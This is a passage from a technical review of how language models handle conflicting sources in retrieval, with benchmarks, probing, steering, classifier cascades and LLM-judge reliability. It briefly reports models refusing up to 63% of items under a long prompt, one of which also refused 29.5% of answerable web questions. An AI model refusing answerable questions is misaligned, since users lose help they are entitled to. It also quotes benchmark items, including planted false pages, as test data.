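| Inferential | 787 | 5.7 | 25.4% | Logic and science problems, medical cases |
| Temporal | 960 | 2.3 | 93.5% | CONFLICTBANK, CONFLICTS |
| Granularity | 1,020 | 5.4 | 7.4% | Reviews, medical cases |
| Perspective | 1,010 | 4.5 | 49.5% | News articles, debatable claims |
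| Ambiguity | 1,000 | 2.9 | 0% | AmbigDocs |

A conflict is explicit if a reader can find it by comparing statements, with at most one inference. It is implicit if the reader has to combine several texts and make at least two inferences. If one person says a policy is beneficial and another says it is harmful, they disagree explicitly. Two newspapers can disagree implicitly by reporting the same event with different facts and emphasis.

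Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 to add material to about 30% of the items. They kept the original gold labels for these items or had people annotate them again, and never used GPT-5's judgement as the label. Two people checked every item where the additions could easily have changed the correct answer. The other 70% keep their original texts, though some original texts, such as the CONFLICTBANK passages, were also written by a language model.

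In one temporal item, the question is which university Alvaro Mata attended in 2030. The first text places him at Cleveland State University in the early 2000s. The second is an invented news report from December 2038 about his 14 years at Macquarie University. A reader can subtract 14 from 2038, conclude that he arrived in 2024, and answer "Macquarie". This tests reasoning about dates, which is quite different from recognising that a real page is out of date. The reader has no newer page to prefer and doesn't need to know whether the world has changed.

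The misinformation items can be harder to settle. In one, the question is whether drugs that activate the enzyme AMPK, such as metformin, reduce established lung fibrosis in mice. One text correctly reports that metformin does, but two false texts in the same scientific style report the opposite. The item includes no journal, date or author to help a reader choose, and siding with the majority gives the wrong answer. A model that answers "yes" is probably recalling the research from training or guessing.

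In one inferential item, the question is whether the Czech conductor Miroslav Venhoda loved music. The texts establish that he was a musician and that some musicians love music. Another text suggests that people who write books on musical practice, as he did, are often enthusiasts. A different one notes that a scholar may study religious chant for historical reasons. The correct answer is "uncertain".

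### How well did models find the right answer?

For temporal, misinformation and inferential conflicts, Yang and colleagues measured how often the model gave the gold answer. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Temporal | Misinformation | Inferential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0 | 61.5 | 43.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9 | 54.6 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.5 | 51.4 | 44.1 |
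| gpt-oss-20b | 63.2 | 51.8 | 35.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.7 | 46.0 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5 | 27.5 | 24.8 |

No model answered half of the inferential items correctly. Some of these items have only three possible answers, "true", "false" and "uncertain", so random guessing would get about a third of those right. The strongest models tested date from 2025, and current ones may well do better.

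Grounding is a poor substitute for accuracy when a source is false, because a response that repeats the false text still counts as grounded. On the misinformation items, the supplied texts supported 89.9% of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses, the highest share of any model, but only Llama 3.1 8B answered fewer of those items correctly.

Yang and colleagues used their Balance score for granularity, perspective and ambiguity conflicts. A lower score means the sources were used more equally. The best scores, multiplied by 100, were 20.2 for granularity (GPT-5), 20.5 for ambiguity (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 29.8 for perspective (GPT-5).

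### The first text counts most

All seven models drew more on texts that appeared earlier in the input. Yang and colleagues give the clearest figures for Llama 3.1 8B and also report the effect of shuffling the texts.

| Type | Equal share, given the average number of texts | Share of the first text | Share of the first text after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 34% | 69.0% | 59.0% |
| Granularity | 19% | 38.4% | 35.3% |
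| Perspective | 22% | 35.0% | 47.4% |

Shuffling the texts reduced the first text's contribution from 69.0% to 59.0%, which suggests that content and position both explain some of the original lead. Shuffling should have removed most of that lead if the first texts had dominated only because they were longer or more informative. With gpt-oss-20b, too, most of the lead wasn't removed, and the first text still contributed 55.2% on ambiguity items.

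So when a user asks an ambiguous question, the person or place on the top page may take up most of the response. It's less clear that models favour the first source in general. Triedman and Shmatikov summarise the CONFLICTBANK results as showing that larger models prefer later texts. In the HOH test of outdated passages, Llama did best when the current passage came first, and Qwen did best when it came last. Those tests asked for a single answer, whereas the shares above come from short summaries. The direction of the bias probably depends on the model, the prompt and the task.

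### Signs of conflict inside the model

When a model ignores a conflict, it may have failed to detect it, or detected it but failed to act on it. To distinguish these cases, Yang and colleagues examined activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it reads a prompt, in two open models. They paired each item with a consistent version that kept only texts that agree. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify from the activations alone which version the model had read.

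Yang and colleagues scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random conflicting prompt above a random consistent one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes for most conflict types scored above 0.85 in the middle and later layers. Temporal and ambiguity conflicts became detectable earliest, while misinformation and inferential conflicts took more layers. They conclude that models often detect conflicts but then handle them badly. Similarly, GPT-4 could identify most contradictions in WikiContradict when asked but rarely mentioned them in its answers.

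However, the probes may have detected how much text a prompt contained rather than whether its texts conflicted. Yang and colleagues often removed texts to make the consistent version, so the conflicting prompt was usually longer. In the ambiguity cases, they kept only the texts about one person, which might leave one text out of three. A probe could separate those prompts by the number of texts alone. A fairer comparison would replace the conflicting text with an agreeing one of the same length.

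Length can't be the whole explanation, because some conflicts remained hard to detect. The AUC was high throughout the model for explicit disagreements between debate statements, but stayed near chance for implicit disagreements between news articles. Logic problems showed a smaller gap in the same direction. The models may therefore not detect the subtler conflicts at all, in which case changing how they write the answer wouldn't help.

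Yang and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in activations across items lies along its ten strongest directions. This share was higher in the conflicting versions than in the consistent ones for temporal items, but lower for granularity and ambiguity items. They suggest that the model reduces a temporal conflict to the order of events but keeps several meanings active for an ambiguous name. This explanation is plausible but speculative, because the number of texts could affect this measure too.

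### Steering models towards all the texts

The position bias also appeared in the activations. Yang and colleagues compared the activation for a prompt containing all the texts, *c*, with the activations for prompts containing one text each. They reasoned that if the model used the texts equally, *c* should lie near the average of the single-text activations, the neutral centre *μ*. Instead, *c* was shifted towards the first text's activation at every layer.

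Their steering method pushes the activation back. They used 20% of the items to calculate an average *c* and an average *μ* for each layer, and took the direction from the first to the second:

*u* = (average *μ* − average *c*) ÷ length of (average *μ* − average *c*)

As the model writes its answer, they add *u* to its activations. The method needs no training and no correct answers.

This example uses two dimensions, though real activations have thousands. Suppose the first text alone gives the activation (4, 0) and the second alone gives (0, 4), so the centre is (2, 2). Both texts together give (3, 1), which is closer to the first. The direction from (3, 1) to the centre is (−1, 1), or (−0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1. Adding this scaled vector moves the activation to (2.29, 1.71), which is closer to the centre.

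The table compares this method with context-aware steering, an existing method that makes a model rely more on all the supplied texts without rebalancing them. The first three rows show accuracy (higher is better), and the last three show Balance (lower is better).

| Conflict type | Llama 3.1 8B, no steering | Context-aware | Rebalancing | gpt-oss-20b, no steering | Context-aware | Rebalancing |
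|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 19.5 | 34.7 | 38.7 | 63.2 | 65.5 | 64.1 |
| Misinformation | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 52.6 | 56.0 |
| Inferential | 24.8 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 35.7 | 42.1 | 45.7 |
| Ambiguity | 41.5 | 35.7 | 30.8 | 39.8 | 33.4 | 28.8 |
| Granularity | 34.4 | 28.7 | 25.8 | 21.8 | 23.9 | 24.0 |
| Perspective | 36.9 | 33.5 | 27.7 | 34.5 | 31.3 | 32.0 |

Rebalancing nearly doubled Llama's accuracy on temporal conflicts, a gain of 19.2 points. However, context-aware steering gained 15.2 points, so most of the improvement may come from giving the texts more weight in general. With gpt-oss-20b, rebalancing added only 0.9 points on temporal conflicts, less than context-aware steering did, and it made the model use its sources slightly less equally on granularity conflicts. The results on inferential conflicts are more impressive, since rebalancing gained at least 10 points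 with both models and took gpt-oss-20b above every unsteered model in the test.

The method may not work by correcting position bias. The direction *u* runs from prompts with several texts to prompts with one, so it reflects every difference between them, including length. To check whether length explains the effect, a tester could steer a model along the difference between long and short prompts that contain no conflict.

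Using the texts more equally also doesn't show a model which one is false. In the metformin item, equal weight would favour the two false texts. Rebalancing still raised both models' accuracy on misinformation conflicts, perhaps because a model that processes every text is more likely to detect the contradiction and use what it learned in training. The method requires access to a model's activations, so outside users can't apply it to closed models such as GPT-5.

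### Real searches or balanced classes?

Models scored much higher on CONFLICTS than on ContextConflict, but the scores are not directly comparable. With the vanilla prompt, models included the correct answer for 87% to 92% of the single-answer queries in CONFLICTS. In ContextConflict, the best model got 61.5% of the misinformation items right. Most of the single-answer queries in CONFLICTS have no conflict, and a response counts as correct even if it also lists a wrong answer. In ContextConflict, the false texts can outnumber the true one.

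A more basic difference is that ContextConflict doesn't require the model to work out which form of response is appropriate, which is the main difficulty in CONFLICTS. Although the dataset mixes conflict types, Yang and colleagues use one kind of prompt for conflicts with a correct answer and another for those that need a summary. The first asks for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer, and the second for a short response based on the evidence.

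It also has no ordinary items without a conflict, apart from the consistent versions made for the probes. A model that treated every question as disputed would not score lower on the perspective items. The harm from this habit shows up only in a test like CONFLICTS, where the pipeline prompt made the model worse on settled questions.

The advantage of ContextConflict is its size. Khatri and colleagues calculate that with 406 of the CONFLICTS queries, an accuracy score is uncertain by about 4.8 points either way. The gain from the gold type is far larger than that, but the differences between most models are not. With five misinformation queries, one more correct response raises the score by 20 points. A class of 1,000 items is large enough to compare models on each type.

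Comparisons between conflict types are less reliable. ContextConflict draws each type from different datasets, so its temporal conflicts are mostly short invented biographies and its perspective conflicts are news articles or debate statements. If a model does better on one type, the reason could be the subject, length or style of the texts. CONFLICTS has this problem to a lesser extent, because every query comes with web pages in the same format. Some ContextConflict items are also only loosely conflicts. In one granularity item, five reviewers of instant noodle cups comment on the broth, salt, portion size and convenience, and all five could be right.

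Researchers can also combine the two designs. Khatri and colleagues took 96 no-conflict queries from CONFLICTS and changed one page in each to state a wrong answer. This keeps the real search results and supplies enough false sources to study, but the errors are planted.

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, used the CONFLICTS types for a new benchmark of 736 items, including 508 with pages from live searches. They screened a large pool of questions and filled some of the gaps with other material:

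| | CONFLICTS | ContextConflict | Mishra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total items | 458 | 5,781 | 736 |
| No conflict | 161 | 0 | 211 |
| Opinion or perspective | 115 | 1,010 | 109 |
| Outdated or temporal | 62 | 960 | 158 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 1,004 | 37 |

Half of Mishra and colleagues' outdated cases came from old and new versions of Wikipedia articles, but 36 of their 37 misinformation cases came from live searches. So false pages turn up in ordinary search results if researchers look through enough of them. These counts don't show how often this happens, because the researchers selected the items for coverage. A panel of language models also supplied the labels, and people then screened the items.

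The benchmark also includes 128 items whose documents don't contain enough evidence for an answer, so the model should refuse. Cattan and colleagues had removed the 18 queries for which Google found nothing relevant. With a 40-word prompt, four open models refused at most 1.6% of these 128 items. With a detailed 1,965-word prompt, they refused between 23% and 63%. Qwen2.5-7B, which refused most often, also refused 29.5% of the web questions it should have answered.

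## Can a system tell which type of conflict it faces, and use that knowledge?

Models respond much better when the prompt states the type of conflict, but in ordinary use nobody supplies it. Cattan and colleagues therefore tested separately whether models can identify the type themselves. Each model reads a query with its search results and picks one of the five types. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, picking the gold type for 65.3% of queries, and Qwen2.5 72B did worst, at 53.1%. Always answering "no conflict" would score 35%.

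People seem to find the task easier. When Mishra and colleagues had reviewers sort items for their benchmark into the same five types, the reviewers agreed on about 95%. For the training data, which was screened less, they agreed on 83%. The items differ from those in CONFLICTS, so these agreement rates are only a rough guide to how well a model could do.

### Models that return probabilities

A system that only has to choose among five labels doesn't need to write text. In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, the first of a class called decision models or "System One" models. According to Willison's *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (2026), it reads text but returns numbers, such as the probability that a statement is true or a probability for each option in a list. This makes it fast and cheap. For *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), researchers sent it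 346,009 requests for less than ten dollars.

In October 2026, Khatri and colleagues tested 11 decision models from seven providers on CONFLICTS. They set aside 52 queries to choose settings and reported results on the other 406. They gave each model the search results, definitions and examples that Cattan and colleagues had used. The table shows five of the 11, with two Gemini models for comparison.

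| Model | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 queries | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.0% | $3.65 | 2.18 |
| Liquid d1 Ultra | 67.0% | $0.18 | 0.46 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 66.7% | $0.09 | 0.42 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 66.3% | $0.41 | 0.35 |
| Jev 1.13 | 61.8% | $0.19 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.3% | $1.66 | 1.55 |
| ScaleDown Classify-1 | 50.0% | $0.24 | 0.72 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash was significantly more accurate than eight of the decision models. The three best decision models scored 3.0 to 3.7 points lower than Gemini, a gap too small to be sure of with 406 queries. In *SO-Arena* (2026), a general comparison, the best decision models scored about ten points lower than the generative model GPT-6 Luna, so decision models may be relatively good at this task.

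The 65.3% from 2025 isn't a fair baseline for these figures. When Khatri and colleagues reran Gemini 2.5 Flash on all 458 queries, it scored 60.7%, perhaps because Google had changed the model. Extra reasoning didn't help Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 70.0% at its lowest reasoning level and 66.7% at its default. Khatri and colleagues didn't test a larger generative model, so current systems may be able to score higher than 70.0%.

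Nine of the 11 decision models did best on conflicting opinions. The form of the queries may have helped, because many of the opinion queries are yes/no questions from ConflictingQA, while many queries about changing facts come from FreshQA and look quite different. A model could predict the type from the query without detecting any disagreement between the pages. Khatri and colleagues didn't run the models on the queries alone to measure how accurate such predictions would be.

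### Why simpler questions made the task harder

The five types can be separated by a series of yes/no questions. Do the results give different answers? Could all of the answers be correct? Is the topic contested? Has the answer changed over time? Are some results wrong? Khatri and colleagues put these questions to each decision model and combined the probabilities. If *d* is the probability that the answers differ and *c* is the probability that they are compatible, then:

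P(no conflict) = 1 − *d*

P(complementary) = *d* × *c*

P(any of the other three types) = *d* × (1 − *c*)

The last amount is divided among opinion, outdated information and misinformation in proportion to the model's answers to the other three questions.

Accuracy fell for all 11 models, by 10 to 24 points. Khatri and colleagues looked for the cause in Jev 1.13. The average probability it gave that all the answers could be correct was 0.81 on complementary queries and still 0.69 on contested topics. If *d* is 0.95, the complementary type gets 0.95 × 0.69 = 0.66, which leaves only 0.29 for the other three types together. "Opinion" then can't be the most probable type, however high a probability the model gives to the topic being contested. Jev labelled 89 of the 102 opinion queries as complementary.

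Jev's answers have some basis, because a reader can often reconcile two positions by supposing that each is right about different people, as with fasting and diabetes. The single five-way question offers both "complementary" and "conflicting opinions", so the model only has to choose which fits better. That is probably easier than deciding whether two positions could both be right in some sense.

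Khatri and colleagues then used one model's mistakes to revise the order, moving the question about contested topics ahead of the one about compatibility. Jev 1.13 scored 63.5%, about the same as with the five-way question. None of the 11 models improved significantly on its five-way score, and four did significantly worse.

Jev also tended to answer "yes" too readily. On average, it assigned a probability of at least 0.53 that some results were wrong for every conflict type, including queries whose sources agreed. Adjusting the cut-off for a "yes" can help with this kind of bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that a tuned cut-off raised Jev's F1 score from 0.50 to 0.75 on a test of unfair contract terms.

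### Sending uncertain queries to a larger model

A decision model's probabilities also indicate which of its labels are doubtful. Khatri and colleagues used them in a cascade, in which the decision model labeled every query and a larger model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, relabeled the quarter with the lowest confidence. Labeling 1,000 queries cost $0.09 with Perplexity's model and $3.65 with Gemini, so the cascade cost about $1.00, or 27% of the cost of using Gemini alone.

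| Decision model | Accuracy alone | Least confident quarter sent to Gemini | Random quarter sent to Gemini | Cost compared with Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid d1 Ultra | 67.0% | 70.9% | 67.7% | 31% |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 66.7% | 70.2% | 67.6% | 27% |
| Jev 1.13 | 61.8% | 68.5% | 63.9% | 30% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 66.3% | 67.0% | 67.2% | 37% |
| ScaleDown Classify-1 | 50.0% | 56.4% | 55.0% | 31% |

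Eight of the 11 cascades were statistically tied with Gemini 3.8 Flash alone. Khatri and colleagues acknowledge that, with 406 queries, a tied cascade could still be a few points worse. The random column shows how much of each gain comes from choosing the right queries. GPT-6 Luna Decisions was one of the most accurate models, but its confidence predicted its errors so poorly that choosing queries at random worked just as well.

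Confidence can be useful for a cascade even if the probabilities are off, because a cascade only needs wrong answers to get lower probabilities than right ones. In *TypedBench*, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) found that Jev was usually right more often than its probabilities implied, but still tended to be less confident in its wrong answers.

They also found that Jev can be overconfident when information is missing, which could matter more for conflicts. In a test where Jev assigned priorities to customer support tickets, the researchers removed the information that decided between two priority levels, and Jev still gave one of them an average probability of 0.89. If it behaves the same way with search results, a query on the border between two conflict types may never reach the larger model.

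### Dates, order and a planted false page

Khatri and colleagues also changed the search results to find out what the labels depend on. They expected publication dates to help with outdated information, but neither removing the dates nor adding a note of which result was newest significantly changed any decision model's accuracy. They suggest that the models recognise old pages by their content, such as "former" or "as of".

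Dates can still be useful. A model can often tell from undated pages that a count of countries has changed, but it needs to know which page is newest to give the current count. The evidence from CONFLICTS is also limited, because its test set has only 55 outdated queries and some results came without a date. In DRQA, the benchmark of invented company facts, Li and colleagues wrote the outdated documents in the present tense and made the date the only sign of age, so a model would have little chance of recognising them without dates.

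Shuffling the search results changed between 5.4% and 42.1% of a decision model's labels, depending on the model. Some models give different labels even when the input is identical, but for at most 9.4% of queries. Accuracy usually stayed about the same after shuffling, because roughly as many labels went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A user could still get a firm answer one day and a summary of a debate the next because the search engine had reordered its results.

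Khatri and colleagues also tested the models on their 96 no-conflict queries after planting a false answer in one search result for each. GPT-4.1-mini wrote a plausible wrong answer, and a program substituted it for the correct one throughout that result. This changed the correct label to "misinformation". They then compared the models' labels for the altered and original versions.

| Model | Planted copies labelled misinformation | Clean copies labelled misinformation | AUROC |
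|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% | 3.1% | – |
| Jev 1.13 | 66.7% | 17.7% | 0.81 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 50.0% | 3.1% | 0.86 |
| Liquid d1 Ultra | 41.7% | 2.1% | 0.85 |
| Baseten Elephant-1 | 11.5% | 0% | 0.78 |
| ScaleDown Classify-1 | 7.3% | 2.1% | 0.66 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash found about half of the planted pages and raised few false alarms. It labelled another 20% as a different type of conflict and the remaining 28% as having no conflict. Jev found more of the planted pages but raised far more false alarms.

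The last column uses the probability of misinformation instead of the label. It gives the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC that Yang and colleagues used for their probes, which here shows how well that probability separates planted copies from clean ones. Elephant-1 labeled only 11 of the 96 planted copies as misinformation, but its AUROC was 0.78. For example, adding the false page might raise the probability of misinformation from 0.02 to 0.25 and lower that of "no conflict" from 0.85 to 0.50. Misinformation would then be over twelve times as likely as before, but the label would still be "no conflict". Understandably, "no conflict" often remains the most probable label when only one page disagrees with several others.

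Khatri and colleagues suggest flagging misinformation at a lower probability, using a cut-off chosen on separate data. This would catch more false pages but also raise more false alarms, which matter a great deal when false pages are rare. Suppose ten of every 1,000 queries have a false page. A system with Gemini's rates would flag about five of them, along with about 31 queries without one, so only about one warning in seven would be right. With Jev's rates, about one in 27 would be right.

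### A separate rule for each type

ConflictRAG, a May 2026 system by Wang and colleagues, matches its strategy to the conflict type. It compares documents two at a time, so five documents make ten pairs. For each pair, a small classifier estimates whether the documents conflict and whether the conflict is factual, temporal or a matter of opinion. If the classifier's confidence about whether they conflict is below 0.7, GPT-4o-mini decides instead.

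The classifier handled 73% of pairs by itself, which cut the cost by 62% compared with using GPT-4o-mini for every pair. But the second stage raised accuracy only slightly, from 89.2% for the classifier alone to 90.8%, while GPT-4o-mini alone reached 95.1%. Most of the classifier's mistakes must therefore have been on pairs it was confident about, which never reached the larger model.

Once ConflictRAG has a type, it applies the matching rule:

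- For a factual conflict, it scores each source on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others. Criteria on which the sources differ more get more weight. It then ranks each source by its distance from an ideal source and from the worst possible one: closeness = distance from worst ÷ (distance from ideal + distance from worst). A source at distance 0.6 from the worst and 0.2 from the ideal scores 0.75.
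- For a temporal conflict, it prefers the newest source and mentions that the answer has changed.
- For an opinion conflict, it presents all the viewpoints and attributes each to its source.

On 200 factual conflicts, the first rule picked the right source 82.7% of the time. A language model asked to choose did nearly as well, at 78.3%.

Wang and colleagues report an F1 score of 88.7% for detecting conflicts. This looks much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash's 70.0% on CONFLICTS, but the two figures measure different things:

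| | ConflictRAG, 88.7% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 70.0% |
|---|---|---|
| What the system labels | One pair of documents | About nine search results together |
| Possible labels | Conflict or no conflict | Five types |
| Where the conflicts come from | GPT-4o inserted them | Ordinary search results |
| Score | F1 for detecting a conflict | Share of correct labels |

A detector that labelled every opinion conflict as factual could still score 88.7%. When ConflictRAG also had to name the type, its accuracy was 74.3% on the inserted conflicts and 65.7% on AmbigQA, a set of naturally ambiguous questions. These figures aren't comparable with the 70.0%, because ConflictRAG has only four labels and none for complementary answers, which the decision models often confused with opinions.

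Opinion conflicts were the hardest for ConflictRAG to identify, whereas most decision models did best on them. This may be because ConflictRAG's classifier compares numerical summaries of two documents, which may not show whether they disagree about facts or values. The yes/no questions in CONFLICTS may also reveal the conflict type.

### Training a model to name the type first

Mishra and colleagues trained four open models to note whether each document supports an answer, then name the conflict type, and then write a response. To find out which step limited performance, the researchers gave the models the correct result for one step at a time.

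Supplying the correct conflict type raised the share of responses with the expected behaviour by only 1.3 points on average, compared with 24 points in Cattan and colleagues' experiment. The trained models had already learned which response suits which situation, so the label probably added less information. Correct notes on the individual documents, which indicate what the model can rely on, improved grounding for every trained model.

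Adding the correct conflict type to the prompt lowered the untrained models' grounding by 24 points, but grounding barely changed on CONFLICTS. Mishra and colleagues count a claim as grounded only if the response also cites a supporting document, so the models may have become worse at citing rather than less accurate. Either way, adding the type doesn't help every model in every setting.

### Reporting uncertainty instead of a type

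A system can also respond to a conflict without identifying its cause. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) uses a small language model to read each page and score how strongly it supports each possible answer. Any support not assigned to an answer counts as uncertainty. The system then combines the pages one at a time and turns part of any contradiction between them into more uncertainty.

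Suppose one page gives 0.8 of its support to 4 April and another gives 0.8 to 30 May, with 0.2 uncertain in each case. The contradiction is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the uncertainty that the pages share is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. EvidentialRAG moves 60% of the contradiction into uncertainty:

uncertainty = 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.42

The system answers directly when uncertainty is below 0.35, reports that the sources disagree when it is from 0.35 up to 0.65, and declines to answer when it is 0.65 or higher. Here it would report the disagreement. The classical method for combining such evidence discards the contradiction and rescales what is left, which gives an uncertainty of only 0.04 ÷ 0.36 = 0.11. The system would then answer directly, although the two dates have equal support.

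On a set of ambiguous questions, 34.8% of EvidentialRAG's responses contained an unsupported or contradicted claim, compared with 45.3% for Corrective RAG, an existing method. EvidentialRAG also declined to answer more often (39.2% against 25.1%). This accounts for some of the improvement but probably not all, because EvidentialRAG also scored higher on a separate measure of factual accuracy. On questions without conflicts, it declined less often than Corrective RAG.

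As Hossain and colleagues acknowledge, EvidentialRAG considers all sources equally reliable, so it treats a false page like a well-informed source that disagrees. Their measure of "conflict resolution" rewards a response for setting out the competing claims without committing to one. That is appropriate for the Chartreuse monks example, but for the *Prison Break* query it would reward the behaviour that fails on CONFLICTS.

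The order of the pages can also change the outcome, even when the evidence is the same. Suppose four pages support 4 April and one false page supports 30 May, each as strongly as before. If the false page comes last, the formulas give an uncertainty of 0.48 and the system reports a disagreement. If it comes first, the later pages outweigh it, the uncertainty falls to 0.02, and the system answers "4 April".

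### What a wrong type costs

Accuracy counts every wrong label equally, but some do much more harm than others:

| Query and correct type | Mistaken type | What the reader might get |
|---|---|---|
| *Prison Break* premiere (misinformation) | Opinion | The wrong date, presented as one side of a debate |
| Fasting with diabetes (opinion) | Misinformation | One position, with the other left out as an error |
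| Fasting with diabetes (opinion) | Outdated information | The position of the newest page |
| Countries recognising same-sex marriage (outdated) | Complementary | 35, 37 and 38, as if all were correct |
| Same-sex marriage (outdated) | Misinformation | Probably still the right number |

The last mistake is fairly harmless because both types call for a single correct answer. Many other wrong labels may be fairly harmless too. With labels from ten of the 11 decision models, answers followed the expected behaviour about as often as with Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels, even though some of these models were less accurate.

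Presenting a false claim as a viewpoint creates false balance, which could be dangerous if the claim is about a medicine. But the correct answer is still in the response, and the reader can check both sources. Dropping a minority view as an error is harder to notice because the reader doesn't learn that anyone disagrees, and it would be serious if the view later proved right. Khatri and colleagues warn that cheap conflict classification could also be misused to suppress minority viewpoints.

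People can disagree about whether a claim is false or disputed. Cattan and colleagues' prompt illustrates misinformation with the question of Israel's capital, giving Jerusalem as the correct answer and Tel Aviv as the incorrect one. Israel's government sits in Jerusalem, but the city's status is disputed and most countries keep their embassies in or near Tel Aviv. An annotator could reasonably have classified a question about Jerusalem's status under conflicting opinions.

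A system could account for the severity of these errors by choosing the response with the lowest expected loss, instead of the response suited to the most probable type of conflict. Suppose it gives misinformation a probability of 0.55 and opinion 0.45, and its designers consider dropping a genuine view three times as bad as presenting a false claim as a view. Treating the conflict as misinformation has an expected loss of 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, and reporting both positions has an expected loss of 0.55 × 1 = 0.55. The system should therefore report both, although misinformation is more likely.

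This works only if the probabilities are reasonably accurate. When Sharma and colleagues penalized some mistakes more than others, acting on Jev's probabilities sometimes led to a higher penalty than taking its top answer. A developer would first have to compare the probabilities with the correct types on a large set of real queries, and the five natural cases of misinformation in CONFLICTS are far too few for that.

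## How far can the scores be trusted?

Khatri and colleagues repeated the main CONFLICTS experiment in October 2026, using the same benchmark and a model with the same name, and far more responses passed than in the original. The difference has several possible causes, most of which could affect other benchmarks too.

### The same experiment with different scores

In their run, Cattan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash both to write the answers and to judge whether each one followed the expected behaviour. Khatri and colleagues did the same in theirs, then had a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, mark the same answers.

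| Conflict type given to the model | Original run | Rerun, Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | Rerun, Gemini 3.8 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 87.9% | 91.1% |
| Predicted by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.1% | 91.6% | 89.7% |
| Gold type | 88.0% | 95.3% | 96.8% |

Gold types helped in every column. Predicted types added 9.4 points in the original run, but in the rerun their apparent benefit depended on the judge. The score rose by only 3.7 points with the first judge and fell by 1.5 with the second, a drop that could easily be chance.

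Leaving out 52 of the 458 queries can't explain the rerun's higher scores. Even if all 52 answers had failed in the original run, the other 406 would have scored only 74%. The judge's instructions are a more likely cause. Cattan and colleagues gave the judge two or three good and bad examples for each conflict type. Khatri and colleagues gave one of each, and wrote their own pair for the no-conflict type because the original paper has none. They also told the judge to ignore length and writing quality. Google may also have changed the hosted model, since the model predicted conflict types less accurately in the rerun than in 2025.

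The largest difference is on opinion queries. In the rerun, 82.4% of the answers written without a type passed. The closest original figure is 36.2%, from the version of the model that reasons first. Either the newer answers describe disputes much better, or the new judge accepts answers that the old one would have rejected. Having both versions of the judge grade the same answers would show which.

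Neither judge in the rerun saw the search results, so on an opinion query they could check whether a response describes a debate, but not whether it omits a position that half the pages take.

### Why 92% agreement can hide a lenient judge

Khatri and colleagues had two people mark 100 of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The two people agreed with each other on 92%. The first judge agreed with their majority on 92%, and the second judge on 87%.

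These figures look reassuring, but the majority accepted 90 of the 100 answers, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each accepted their usual share of answers but chose them at random. The published figures imply that each rater accepted about 86% of the answers. By chance, both would accept 74% of the answers (0.86 × 0.86) and both would reject 2% (0.14 × 0.14), so they would agree on 76%.

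| Raters | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two people | 92% | 76% | 0.67 |
| First judge and the people's majority | 92% | 85% | 0.46 |

The second row implies that the judge accepted about 88 of the 90 answers that passed, but also about six of the ten that failed. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by averaging their accuracy on good answers and on bad ones. This judge scores 98% on good answers and 40% on bad ones, which averages to 69%, compared with 50% for a judge that accepted everything.

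The human verdicts are uncertain too. The two people disagreed about eight answers, which Khatri and colleagues counted as passes. Those eight were nearly half of the answers that at least one person rejected.

A lenient judge also makes improvements look smaller, because many of the bad answers were already passing. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a correction:

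corrected score = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects. Correcting for a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.40 lowers the first judge's scores from 87.9%, 91.6% and 95.3% to about 73%, 83% and 93%. Predicted types then add about 10 points and gold types about 20, close to the original gains of 9.4 and 22.3. The judge's leniency may therefore explain most of the difference in the gains.

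This calculation is rough because the specificity comes from only ten answers. The 95% confidence interval for the specificity, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, runs from about 17% to 69%, so the corrected score without a type could be anywhere from 32% to 85%. Lee and colleagues calculate that even with a better judge (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7), getting an interval less than ten points wide can take about 200 human-marked answers. For the rerun, marking more failed answers would help most.

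The correction can also go wrong if the judge's error rates differ between the systems being compared. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with one set of error rates for both models made Gemma appear 33 points behind. The judge was much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

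Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each model. The same problem could arise with different prompts on CONFLICTS, since the judge may mark an answer as correct when the prompt names a conflict type, even if the answer handles the sources badly.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

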